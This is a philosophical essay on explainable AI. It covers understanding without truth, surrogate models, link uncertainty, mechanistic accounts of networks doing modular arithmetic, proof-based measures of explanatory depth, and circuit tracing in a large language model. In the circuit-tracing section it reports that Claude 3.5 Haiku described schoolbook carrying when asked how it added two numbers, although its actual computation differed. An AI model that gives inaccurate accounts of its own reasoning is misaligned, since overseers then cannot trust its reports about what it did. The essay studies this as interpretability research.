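Páez argues that explainable AI should aim at understanding rather than explanations in the traditional philosophical sense. Such explanations have to be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true explanation of why an opaque model reached a particular decision. Like Elgin, he thinks understanding doesn't require truth. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can use it to understand the system as long as the lines, stations and connections are right.

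Páez thinks surrogate models are the best representations of this kind. A short decision tree, for example, shows which inputs matter and how they combine, so someone who studies it can gain objectual understanding of the complex model it imitates. He considers understanding a single decision a local variety of objectual understanding. To understand why the X-ray network flagged a patient, the radiologist must be able to say what it would have done with a different image, and this requires some knowledge of how it treats images in general.

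Páez contrasts objectual understanding with functional understanding, which concerns what something does or is for. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, but also because its owner set it to wake her. Someone can know about the setting without knowing anything about circuits. Páez says methods that only vary a model's inputs and record its outputs provide functional understanding. He thinks this isn't enough to tell whether the model relies on patterns that will disappear in new data.

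The contrast is hard to maintain. A surrogate usually imitates only the complex model's outputs, so it doesn't reveal the internal workings either. The researchers who swapped the markers only varied inputs and recorded outputs, yet they found the kind of pattern that worries Páez.

Páez's claim that a network's decisions have no true explanation also seems too strong. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a later chapter, he argues that nobody can verify the values inside the network, partly because many different parameter settings would have predicted equally well. But anyone with a copy of a trained network, such as the hospital's, can read its parameters. The other good settings only make it hard to say in advance which network training will produce. His better argument is that the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. This makes true explanations difficult, but partial ones are still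 possible, such as "The marker pushed the output towards positive", which the swap test supports.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter reject the focus on surrogates for a different reason. They say that surrogates resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. Páez agrees but considers the resemblance an advantage. He also agrees that a surrogate can mislead someone who doesn't know where it fails, and admits that surrogates can give "false assurances of comprehensibility". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that every surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Páez replies that a surrogate only has to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase he takes from Elgin.

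In the later chapter, he follows de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski in treating understanding as the ability to use what one knows, for example to repair or game a system. How well someone understands a model through a surrogate then depends on how well they grasp the connections the surrogate shows.

Researchers can test for such abilities, but the results don't clearly favour surrogates. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people given rules became better at identifying the factor behind a system's advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations. Páez cites the study against counterfactual explanations, which improved neither ability. But by his own standard, the rules don't seem to have helped much either.

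Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also require a person's inferences about changed cases to be correct. Páez thinks this is too strict, because many claims about what would have happened cannot be verified. The objection is reasonable for economies and climates but much weaker for a trained model, since anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again.

### From the model to the disease

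Doctors usually care more about a disease than about a network that detects it. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use an opaque network to understand a phenomenon. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She starts with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of coins stand for people of two races, and a checkerboard stands for a neighbourhood. A coin moves to a free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when as few as 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind.

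Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, which describes causes that could produce a phenomenon. It shows that segregation could arise from individual preferences without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation describes the causes that did produce the phenomenon. To give one, Schelling would have needed evidence that people in real cities move because of such preferences. Limited evidence of this kind appeared about twenty years later, and it helped people understand segregation. Sullivan points out that it doesn't matter whether someone runs the model on a computer or with coins, or which programming language they use. Knowing more about such details would not have helped anyone understand segregation.

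She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is connected with melanoma, so link uncertainty is low.
- Deep Patient, whose developers trained it on the medical records of over 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical problems. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and Sullivan thinks a good deal of link uncertainty remains.
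- A third network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay with 91 per cent accuracy, and it reached 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation, but the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles. Link uncertainty is very high.

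Scientists can learn much more about the phenomenon from the mole network than from the one that guesses orientation. Since all three are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain the difference.

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that this depends on what she means by understanding. They think her claim is defensible but not very significant if she means something undemanding, and false if she means explanatory understanding, because scientists' poor understanding of neural networks does limit what they can understand with them. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025) adds that strong evidence for a link may show only that the network tracks correlations accurately. Doctors could have such evidence about Deep Patient and still not know why a particular patient is ill.

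Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about how-actually explanations, and Schelling's model helps to show why. Schelling wrote the rule that moves the coins, so later researchers knew which claim about real people to test. Sullivan herself notes, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, that machine learning models are driven by data, not by theories or hypotheses. If a network has found a rule, researchers have to discover what the rule is before they can look for evidence that it holds in the world. In the X-ray case, researchers identified the bad link by finding out what the networks relied on.

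Sullivan accepts some of this, since she requires modellers to know broadly how a network works and recommends heat maps for checking whether it relies on irrelevant features. So the disagreement is partly about how much scientists need to understand about a network, and the answer depends on whether they are asking how a disease could arise or how it actually arises.

### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

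Suppose a network predicts a disease perfectly and an explanation describes the network perfectly. Oh and Jin argue that this still would not justify a claim about how the disease works. They write *f* for the phenomenon, treated as a function from inputs to outcomes, *h\** for the trained model, and *g\** for the explanation. An explanation method *E* produces the explanation from the model, so *g\** = *E*(*h\**). The model approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the model:

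*f* ← *h\** ← *g\**

Their argument has four steps:

1. To find out whether the model is reliable, researchers compare its outputs with outcomes in the world. If they match, there is reason to trust its predictions.
2. To find out whether the explanation is faithful, researchers compare it with the model. If they match, the explanation describes the model correctly.
3. A claim about the structure of the phenomenon is about the causes or mechanisms that produce the outcomes.
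4. Neither comparison involves those causes or mechanisms. However well both turn out, they can't show that the model works in the way the phenomenon does.

The X-ray networks are the easiest case, because testing at new hospitals exposed the problem. Oh and Jin then imagine a misleading feature that predicts the disease at every hospital where anyone can test. Patient positioning might be such a feature, if technicians always position sick people differently from healthy ones. A network that relied on positioning would then make the same predictions on every available image as one that relied on signs of disease. Testing at more hospitals of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

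A single sick patient in a healthy person's position would settle the matter, but this scenario includes no such patient. Researchers would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. To do either, they would need knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice that they couldn't get from the two comparisons. A faithful explanation would still be useful because it would reveal that one of the networks relies on positioning, but a radiologist would have to add that positioning isn't a sign of disease.

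Finally, Oh and Jin imagine two networks that give the right output for every possible input, without relying on any misleading feature. One computes its outputs through steps that match how the disease works, and the other uses different steps. Both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happened to have the matching network would believe something true about the disease, but only by luck, since the other network would have passed the same checks. A detailed circuit analysis would not help, because it would only describe the network more precisely.

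Researchers could try to avoid this by building causal assumptions into the network, so that it can only compute its outputs in the way the disease produces its effects. Oh and Jin reply that the researchers would then get back the assumptions they had put in. Such assumptions could stop the network from relying on positioning, but they would not determine how it carries out each permitted step.

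The argument from luck seems to assume too much. Oh and Jin say that a true belief cannot be justified by credentials that a false one could have equally well. By that standard, a positive result from a good but imperfect medical test would never justify a diagnosis. A better reason for their conclusion is that nobody knows how often accurate networks share the structure of what they predict, whereas doctors have a comparable record of roughly how often a good test is right. Oh and Jin also cite later work in which Sullivan says that these networks often rely on relationships very unlike the causal ones in the world.

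Oh and Jin reject only what they call the strong reading, on which a reliable model and a faithful explanation together provide a how-actually explanation. On their weak reading, the two can provide a how-possibly explanation, or a hypothesis worth investigating. Even then, the hypothesis must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or be open to testing. If a heat map highlighted an unfamiliar pattern in the lungs, for example, radiologists could reasonably investigate it as a possible sign of COVID-19. They would have no reason to investigate the laterality marker, even if the map highlighted it just as strongly.

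### How networks can still help to explain the world

Beisbart considers a scientist who has trained a network to predict the weather and knows little about how it works. The network predicts a cold day, and Beisbart asks what the scientist would need to understand why the day will be cold. He answers that the scientist must have an explanation that is correct in central respects, accept it with justification, and be able to draw inferences from it.

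The network supplies an argument of a kind: today's conditions are such and such, tomorrow's depend on them in the way the network computes, so tomorrow will be cold. But the scientist can't tell whether this computation contains a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. An ordinary computer simulation of the weather may be just as hard to follow, but its programmers wrote the equations of fluid motion into it, so they know it contains an explanation.

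Scientists sometimes find a known law in a network. Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this result "explanation in, explanation out" because they had already built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network.

Beisbart allows that networks can help in weaker senses. Scientists may have good reason to think that a network contains the correct explanation even though they can't state it, just as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the location themselves. They may also become familiar enough with a network to anticipate its predictions. Beisbart counts this familiarity as some objectual understanding of the weather, but not as explanatory understanding, because the scientists aren't reasoning from an explanation. They can also run the network to find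 out what would happen under other conditions, although they can then draw the inferences only together with the network.

If a network predicted successfully across an extremely broad range of cases, it might be reasonable to infer that it had found the relevant laws or causes. Beisbart does not object to this inference in principle, but thinks the networks he discusses predict too narrow a range of cases. Oh and Jin's perfect but differently built network suggests that such an inference would never be conclusive, though it could still be a good one.

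Running a model many times can help more. Knüsel and Baumberger studied a machine learning model of the Earth's surface temperature that reproduced the observed warming when they included human influences on the climate, but not when they left them out. This suggests that human influence is at least a partial cause of the warming. Beisbart points out that the inference works only if the model tracks the connection accurately and no other cause changes along with the one under study, which researchers can judge only if they already know a good deal about the climate. Even then, they have identified a cause without learning how it produces the warming.

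### Questions to write down first

Before rating an explanation for breadth, depth or anything else, an assessor should write down the answers to these questions:

1. Who is supposed to gain understanding, and what do they already know?
2. Do they want to understand one output, the model as a whole, or something in the world? If it is the model, for what range of inputs?
3. Which representation will they use, and does it come with information about where it fails?
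4. If they want to understand something in the world, are they asking how it could happen or how it does happen?
5. What evidence from outside the model connects it to the world, and who has checked it?

A hospital deciding whether to trust one result from the X-ray network might answer that a radiologist needs to understand a single output, using a heat map and a note about the training images. The last two questions then don't apply to the rating, although the hospital will still need evidence that the network is accurate. A research group hoping to find new signs of COVID-19 might use the same heat map, but it would have to answer all five questions.

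## How much of the model an explanation covers, and how well it connects the parts

Breadth is the easiest dimension to start with because parts of it can be counted. Depth is harder to judge, partly because people use the word to mean different things. It makes sense to assess the two together, since a method often gains one by giving up some of the other.

### Counting what an explanation covers

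Coverage is the share of a model's inputs, behaviours or internal components that an explanation applies to. These shares can differ greatly. An account of how a language model adds numbers might hold for every sum a user could type, but it would cover only one of the model's many behaviours and perhaps a tiny part of its network.

A local explanation, such as a heat map, covers a single input and may not hold for any other. A global surrogate covers every input but is usually wrong about some of them. Other methods produce rules that apply to a stated range of inputs. The computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed one such method, Anchors, in 2018. An anchor is a condition on a few features under which the model almost always gives the same output, however the other features vary. Its coverage is the share of inputs that meet the condition, and its precision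 is the share of those inputs for which the model gives the stated output. The user sets a minimum precision, and the method searches for a rule that reaches it and covers as many inputs as possible.

The loan model shows how the two numbers pull against each other. This table counts its eight kinds of applicant equally.

| Explanation | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if stable income, guarantor and no favoured postcode | 12.5% | 100% |
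| Approve if stable income and guarantor | 25% | 100% |
| Approve if stable income | 50% | 75% |
| Refuse if no stable income | 50% | 100% |
| Surrogate: approve if stable income, otherwise refuse | 100% | 87.5% |

Dropping conditions from the first rule widens its coverage, but eventually the rule starts to make mistakes. A broader rule isn't always less accurate, though, since the rule about refusals covers half the applicants with no mistakes. Coverage also depends on who applies. If nine in ten real applicants had a stable income, the rule about refusals would cover only a tenth of applicants. A coverage figure therefore means little without a description of the population.

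Local explanations also differ in how many cases they cover. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes a measure called effective complexity, which is the number of most important features that must be held fixed before the rest can vary with little effect on the prediction. For a loan applicant without a stable income, the effective complexity is one, because no other feature can change the refusal. For an applicant with a stable income and a guarantor, it is two. For an applicant with a stable income but neither of the other advantages, it is three, so an explanation of that refusal applies to nobody else.

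Coarser features can also make an explanation broader. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to distinguish the twelve scribes of a twelfth-century bible using ten measurements of their writing, then replaced the exact measurements with ranges. The mutual information between the original and simplified measurements, which is how much can be learned about one from the other, fell from 8.80 to 0.92. The mutual information between the measurements and the tree's predictions fell only from 0.49 to 0.41. Many writing samples now had the same description, so an explanation of one applied to more of them, with little loss of information about what the tree would predict.

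For explanations made up of examples, they measure how varied the examples are and how badly they represent the model's treatment of a class. They compared three ways of choosing six examples of each digit for a network that recognises rotated handwritten digits. The method with the most representative examples also had the least varied ones. Someone who looked at its 4s might conclude that a 4 has a thin stroke and an open top. That conclusion may be reliable for the 4s it fits, but the other methods found 4s with quite different strokes, including one with a closed top. The most varied examples were the least representative, but they suggested that the network might confuse 7 with 2, a weakness that the less varied examples didn't show.

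### Why many local explanations do not add up

A person can collect many correct local explanations and still misunderstand the model as a whole. Suppose a loan officer asks, for every applicant she sees, which single change would have reversed the decision. For an applicant with a stable income, a guarantor and a favoured postcode, only losing the stable income would have done so. For an applicant with no stable income but a guarantor, a favoured postcode or both, only gaining a stable income would have. If she met only these four kinds of applicant, all her explanations would be correct, but she would naturally and wrongly conclude that the model ignores guarantors and postcodes.

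If she had seen all eight kinds, she could have worked out the rule. But a model with twenty yes-or-no inputs has more than a million possible combinations, and a thousand explanations of single cases would cover less than 0.1% of them. She would have to generalise from those cases to understand how the model treats the rest.

In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) argues that a counterfactual explains something only because it suggests a generalisation. If a baseball breaks a window, it helps to hear that a slower ball would not have broken it, because the listener infers that balls above a certain speed break glass. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but someone who doesn't think of gravity learns very little from that.

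Many counterfactuals about models are unhelpful in this way. Buijsman cites an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue. The change is small and the counterfactual is true, but it is hard to tell from it how the classifier would label other pictures. It might treat anything yellow as a banana, or only yellow things of a certain shape.

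The experiments he reviews mostly support him. Chromik and colleagues found that people generalise from a collection of local attributions, but usually incorrectly. In two studies by Lim and others, users predicted a system's behaviour most accurately when they had its decision rules. The experiment by van der Waa and colleagues looks like an exception, because rules did not improve people's predictions. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision.

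A researcher can combine local explanations into a broader account of a model by gathering them systematically and fitting a pattern to them. But the researcher has then built a global surrogate, and a reader's broader understanding would come from the fitted pattern.

### Three senses of depth

For Elgin, understanding is deeper when its parts are more tightly connected. One loan officer may know that income, guarantor and postcode all affect the decision, while another also knows that income is necessary, along with at least one of the other two. Both know which inputs matter, but the second understands the decision more deeply because they also know how the inputs work together.

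Philosophers of science often mean something else. Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward proposed in 2003 that one explanation is deeper than another if it answers a wider range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Buijsman adapts Woodward's theory of explanation to trained models. Let *b* be the model and *X*₁ the input to explain. An explanation is a general rule *G* such that:

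- *G*(*X*₁) equals *b*(*X*₁), within a chosen margin of error;
- there is at least one other input *X*₂ for which *G* also matches *b* within that margin, and for which *b* gives a different output.

This requirement is easy to meet, since the rule has to be right about only one changed case. Explanations that meet it differ in depth. In his view, a rule is better if it has more abstract variables, a broader scope or greater accuracy.

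The causes here are causes of the model's output, and these may run in the opposite direction to causes in the world. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, not the other way round. But if a program calculates the height from the shadow's length and the angle of the sun, the shadow's length explains the program's answer.

This second sense of depth is hard to separate from breadth. For a flagpole or an epidemic, covering more actual cases clearly differs from saying what would have happened in cases that never arose. For a trained model the difference nearly disappears, because a changed case is just another input that someone can run. If a rule lets us answer more "what if" questions about inputs, it also has more coverage, so an assessor who scores it for both breadth and depth counts the same merit twice.

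In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) follow the philosopher Peter Achinstein in treating explaining as answering questions. Their software estimates how well a text answers basic questions such as why, how, what for and what if about each aspect of its subject, and averages the results to give the text's degree of explainability. They tested it in studies with more than 190 people on a healthcare system and a finance system, and report that higher scores went with greater explainability. The score is a useful check on whether an explanation leaves out whole types of question, but it measures breadth better than depth, because a text could answer every question separately without connecting the answers. By design, it also does not measure whether the answers are true.

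Depth in the third sense means explaining the computation that produces the model's behaviour. The full table of the loan model is enough to answer every question about changed inputs, but if the model were a network, the table would not show which component did what. An engineer would need a deeper explanation to learn what would happen if she removed a component, or why training had produced this rule and not another. These could also be called "what if" questions, but they are about changes inside the network, so covering more inputs would not answer them.

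### A network that adds on a clock

The best-known deep explanation of a trained network concerns a very narrow task, modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add the numbers from 0 to 112 in this way. Any sum of 113 or more is reduced by 113, so 100 + 30 is 17. The researchers used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training.

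The trained network got almost every sum right, including those it had never seen. One short sentence, that it adds and wraps around at 113, therefore covers nearly all its inputs and answers nearly every question about changed inputs. What remained unknown was how it did this. By studying its parameters and internal values, the researchers arrived at the following method:

1. The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents this position by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The main network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
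2. Its middle layers combine the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum. They do this with identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output layers compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). If *c* is correct, then *a*+*b*−*c* is either 0 or 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1.
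4. The network adds up the cosines for the five frequencies and outputs the *c* with the highest total.

The last step shows why the network needs more than one circle. On any single circle, some wrong answer is right next to the correct one and has a cosine of about 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score highest. But different circles put different numbers next to each other. For 100 + 30, if the five frequencies count equally, the cosines for the correct answer, 17, add up to 5, while those for 18 add up to about −2.

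Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They looked for repeating patterns in the network's representation of the numbers and found that it made significant use of only six frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. The formula in the third step accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 each closely followed a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

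Finally, they changed the network to test whether the account predicted the effects. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the error by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the error considerably, but removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. This last result is strong evidence for the account, because if it had missed something important, removing everything else should have made the network worse.

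The account also connected facts that had seemed unrelated. Networks trained on this task first memorise their examples and do badly on new sums. After thousands more rounds of training, they suddenly start getting new sums right, which researchers call grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network would use, they could track them during training. The circular method developed gradually between about round 1,400 and round 9,400, while performance on new sums stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. They attribute this to weight decay, a standard part of training that pushes parameters towards zero and so favours methods that need smaller parameters.

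The explanation is therefore deep in both the first and the third sense. It covers nearly all the inputs and about 85 per cent of the middle neurons, but only one task and a few small networks. The researchers say it took a great deal of manual work, which anyone studying larger models would need to automate.

### How far the explanation carries over to other networks

An explanation of one network may not apply to similar ones. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers, with sums that wrap around at 59. They called the method above the Clock and reported that some networks used a different one, which they named the Pizza.

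A network that uses the Pizza method also places the numbers on circles, but then averages the two positions. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the average of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 in clock arithmetic. All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the average is on. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 5 and 11, because their average is the centre, which lies on every line.

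The weakness makes the two methods distinguishable. On one circle, the score for a possible answer *c* should be:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in a network whose attention was fixed. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each item in the input influences the others. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With only one circle left, the network got a third of the sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent. Different pairs of numbers fall on opposite sides of circles at different frequencies, so the circles can compensate for each other's errors.

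The researchers found signs of the Clock in a standard transformer. When they varied the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other. Yet all the networks they compared in this way answered every test sum correctly, so no one could have told from the answers alone which method a network used. Someone who understood one network in detail could still have been wrong about the next. The comparison also left out many networks because they did not arrange the numbers in circles. Only about a third of the one-layer networks did so, and roughly 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The researchers left the others for later study.

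McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed the contrast. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one more abstract method. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The abstract method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of nearby candidates on its circle, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share.

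In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied groups of neurons with the same frequency in hundreds of trained networks, and in the two networks that Zhong's group had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both of the published networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

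If the first of these papers is right, the Clock account was correct but too specific, and a more abstract one covers more networks in less detail. If the second is right, the account was wrong that attention multiplies the two positions together, but its circles and final scoring still hold. Whether a network really uses a proposed circuit is a question of fit to the facts, but the dispute also concerns breadth, because researchers had tested the original account mostly on the networks it was based on.

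An explanation of how networks do one task can also apply to another. Networks can learn multiplication with wrap-around as well as addition, but the multiplication networks seemed to use many frequencies, and researchers had concluded that their method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to analysing multiplication with a tool made for addition. Using a tool suited to multiplication, the paper finds that only a few frequencies matter and that the network turns multiplication into addition.

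The trick is to multiply by adding exponents, as with logarithms. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 7. The first six powers of 3 are then 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which is every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 2 times 6 is 12, which wraps around to 5. If the finding holds up, someone who understands how a network adds now also understands most of how another one multiplies. Breadth and depth increase together here because the explanation covers the new cases by connecting them to the old ones.

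### Explanations as proofs

So far, judging an explanation's depth has meant reading it and forming an opinion. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose measuring depth by turning an explanation of a network into a proof that the network achieves some minimum accuracy. They then look at how long the proof is and how high an accuracy it guarantees.

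Their networks pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which is an even simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 of these networks, which were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up in size, and then copy the number that received the most.

A proof doesn't require any of this knowledge. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and counting the correct answers gives its exact accuracy, but no insight. Knowing how the network works makes shorter proofs possible. For example, the researchers show that if it is correct on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in them, it must also be correct on more complicated inputs built from the same numbers. This leaves far fewer cases to check. Since attention grows steadily with the size of a number,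 they can shorten the proof further by treating all sufficiently small numbers together. Where they don't understand part of the network, they have to assume that it does as much harm as possible.

| Proof | Computing steps | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Use the division of the network into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
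| Also use how attention grows with size | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions about the network's structure. The second proof takes roughly four million times fewer steps than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is sixteen times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is only 70 per cent. Some other short proofs in the set of 102 guarantee practically nothing.

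This is a clever way to separate breadth from depth. Every proof covers all possible inputs, so leaving out difficult cases can't make a proof look better. A proof can only become shorter if one argument replaces many separate checks, which requires knowing how the cases are connected. The idea is close to Wilkenfeld's view of understanding as compression. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) interprets the two measures as simplicity and accuracy, and suggests that a good explanation should improve on the best proofs so far in one without getting worse in the other.

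The strength of the guarantee also partly reflects the explanation's quality. Several of the short proofs treat the attention pattern as if it depended only on size, and proofs of this type gave stronger guarantees for networks where that was closer to the truth. But a weak guarantee doesn't always mean a bad explanation, because each simplification adds a small error, and the proof has to assume that these errors build up from one step to the next unless someone can show that they don't. In one case, this made the assumed error many times larger than the real one and the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would be a serious obstacle for larger networks.

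A short proof also does not guarantee that a person understands the network. The length of these proofs is the number of steps a computer takes to check them, and some ways of shortening them are algebraic tricks that few people would find illuminating. The researchers say that their proofs did not lead to any really new insight. They already understood the networks and used the proofs to grade that understanding, which is probably the method's best use.

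### Tracing circuits in a large language model

Nobody has explained a large language model in this much detail. The best-known attempt is a pair of papers that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues, describes the method. Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for part of the network, made up of a much larger number of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical role.

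For a particular prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of which features influenced which others as the model produced its output. They remove the weaker connections, group similar features and test the graph by turning features up or down in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues apply this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

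The model's arithmetic can be compared with the small transformer's. To add 36 and 59, the model used two sets of features in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the result, and the other worked out its last digit, which is addition modulo 10. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation covers every sum and would satisfy most readers, but it doesn't describe the computation shown in the graph.

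The papers acknowledge that their explanations cover little of the model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Ameisen and colleagues report that when their best substitute ran entirely on its own, its most likely next word matched the original model's for about half of a varied set of prompts. For individual graphs, they add correction terms that restore the original output, but these terms represent unexplained computation. Anthropic's summary of the work adds that even for short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand one graph.

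These figures measure different things, so combining them into one score would be a mistake. The quarter is a share of prompts and partly reflects how satisfied the researchers were. The half measures how often a substitute agrees with the model, which is closer to the precision of a surrogate. The "fraction" is a share of computation, and the summary gives no number for it.

Each graph is also a local explanation. It is much deeper than a heat map, but it describes only one prompt, so the problem with collecting local explanations applies to it too. The method also takes the model's attention as given. A graph can show what happened to information after attention moved it from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. The three-step account of Dallas, Texas and Austin may be correct but incomplete, because it leaves out how the model picked out "capital" and "state"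 as the words that mattered.

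## How closely the explanation must fit the facts

An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be correct about the part it covers. Many explanations also contain false claims. The loan surrogate "approve anyone with a stable income" is wrong about one kind of applicant. A language model's claim that it carried the one is a false description of how it computed the sum. Most people would call the first a useful simplification and the second a mistake, but the difference between them is hard to define.

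Rancourt (2014), in *Better understanding through falsehood*, distinguishes whether the thing a person understands has to be true from whether the beliefs they rely on to understand it have to be true. The thing understood sometimes has to be true. For example, nobody can understand why rocks float in air, because they don't. The second question is the disputed one. Requiring every relevant belief to be true would be far too strict. A zoologist who can explain the circulation of bats and experiment on it successfully understands it, even if she is wrong about one minor detail.

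### Felicitous falsehoods

Elgin's favourite example is the ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, with *R* a constant. The law is exactly true only of a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, and no such gas exists.

Physicists have better equations. Van der Waals added a term *a* for attraction and a term *b* for the size of the molecules:

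(*p* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *bn*) = *nRT*

The virial equation adds an endless series of corrections to the ideal gas law and can be made as precise as anyone likes. Yet physicists still use the simple law, and *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) argues that this isn't just for convenience.

For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a container of about 25 litres, the simple law and van der Waals's equation give pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. In half a litre, the simple law gives a pressure about a quarter higher than van der Waals's equation does. When the simple law works, this shows that attraction between molecules and their size hardly matter under those conditions. The virial equation with all its terms would also give the right pressure, but it would be harder to see which terms mattered. Elgin appeals to Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not give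 more information than the purpose requires, because listeners assume that whatever they hear is relevant. She thinks the maxim applies to understanding as well as conversation.

She calls the gas law a felicitous falsehood because its departure from the truth makes it helpful. It works by exemplification, the way a paint sample refers to its own colour. The sample also has a size and a shape, but a customer who knows how to use it ignores them. Textbook diagrams of the Earth's orbit show an ellipse much longer than it is wide, although the real orbit is nearly a circle. The diagram exemplifies being an ellipse, but not those proportions. A reader who doesn't know this will form a false belief about the orbit.

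Elgin also gives the example of a dripping tap. Physicists can treat the water just before a drop breaks off as a line with no width and ignore gravity. This makes the equations solvable and shows why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin claims that a complete calculation, even if someone could do it, would not reveal this because the details of every drip differ. That seems slightly too strong, since someone could compare many complete calculations and notice the common shape. But they would have to disregard the differences between drips, which the idealization already leaves out.

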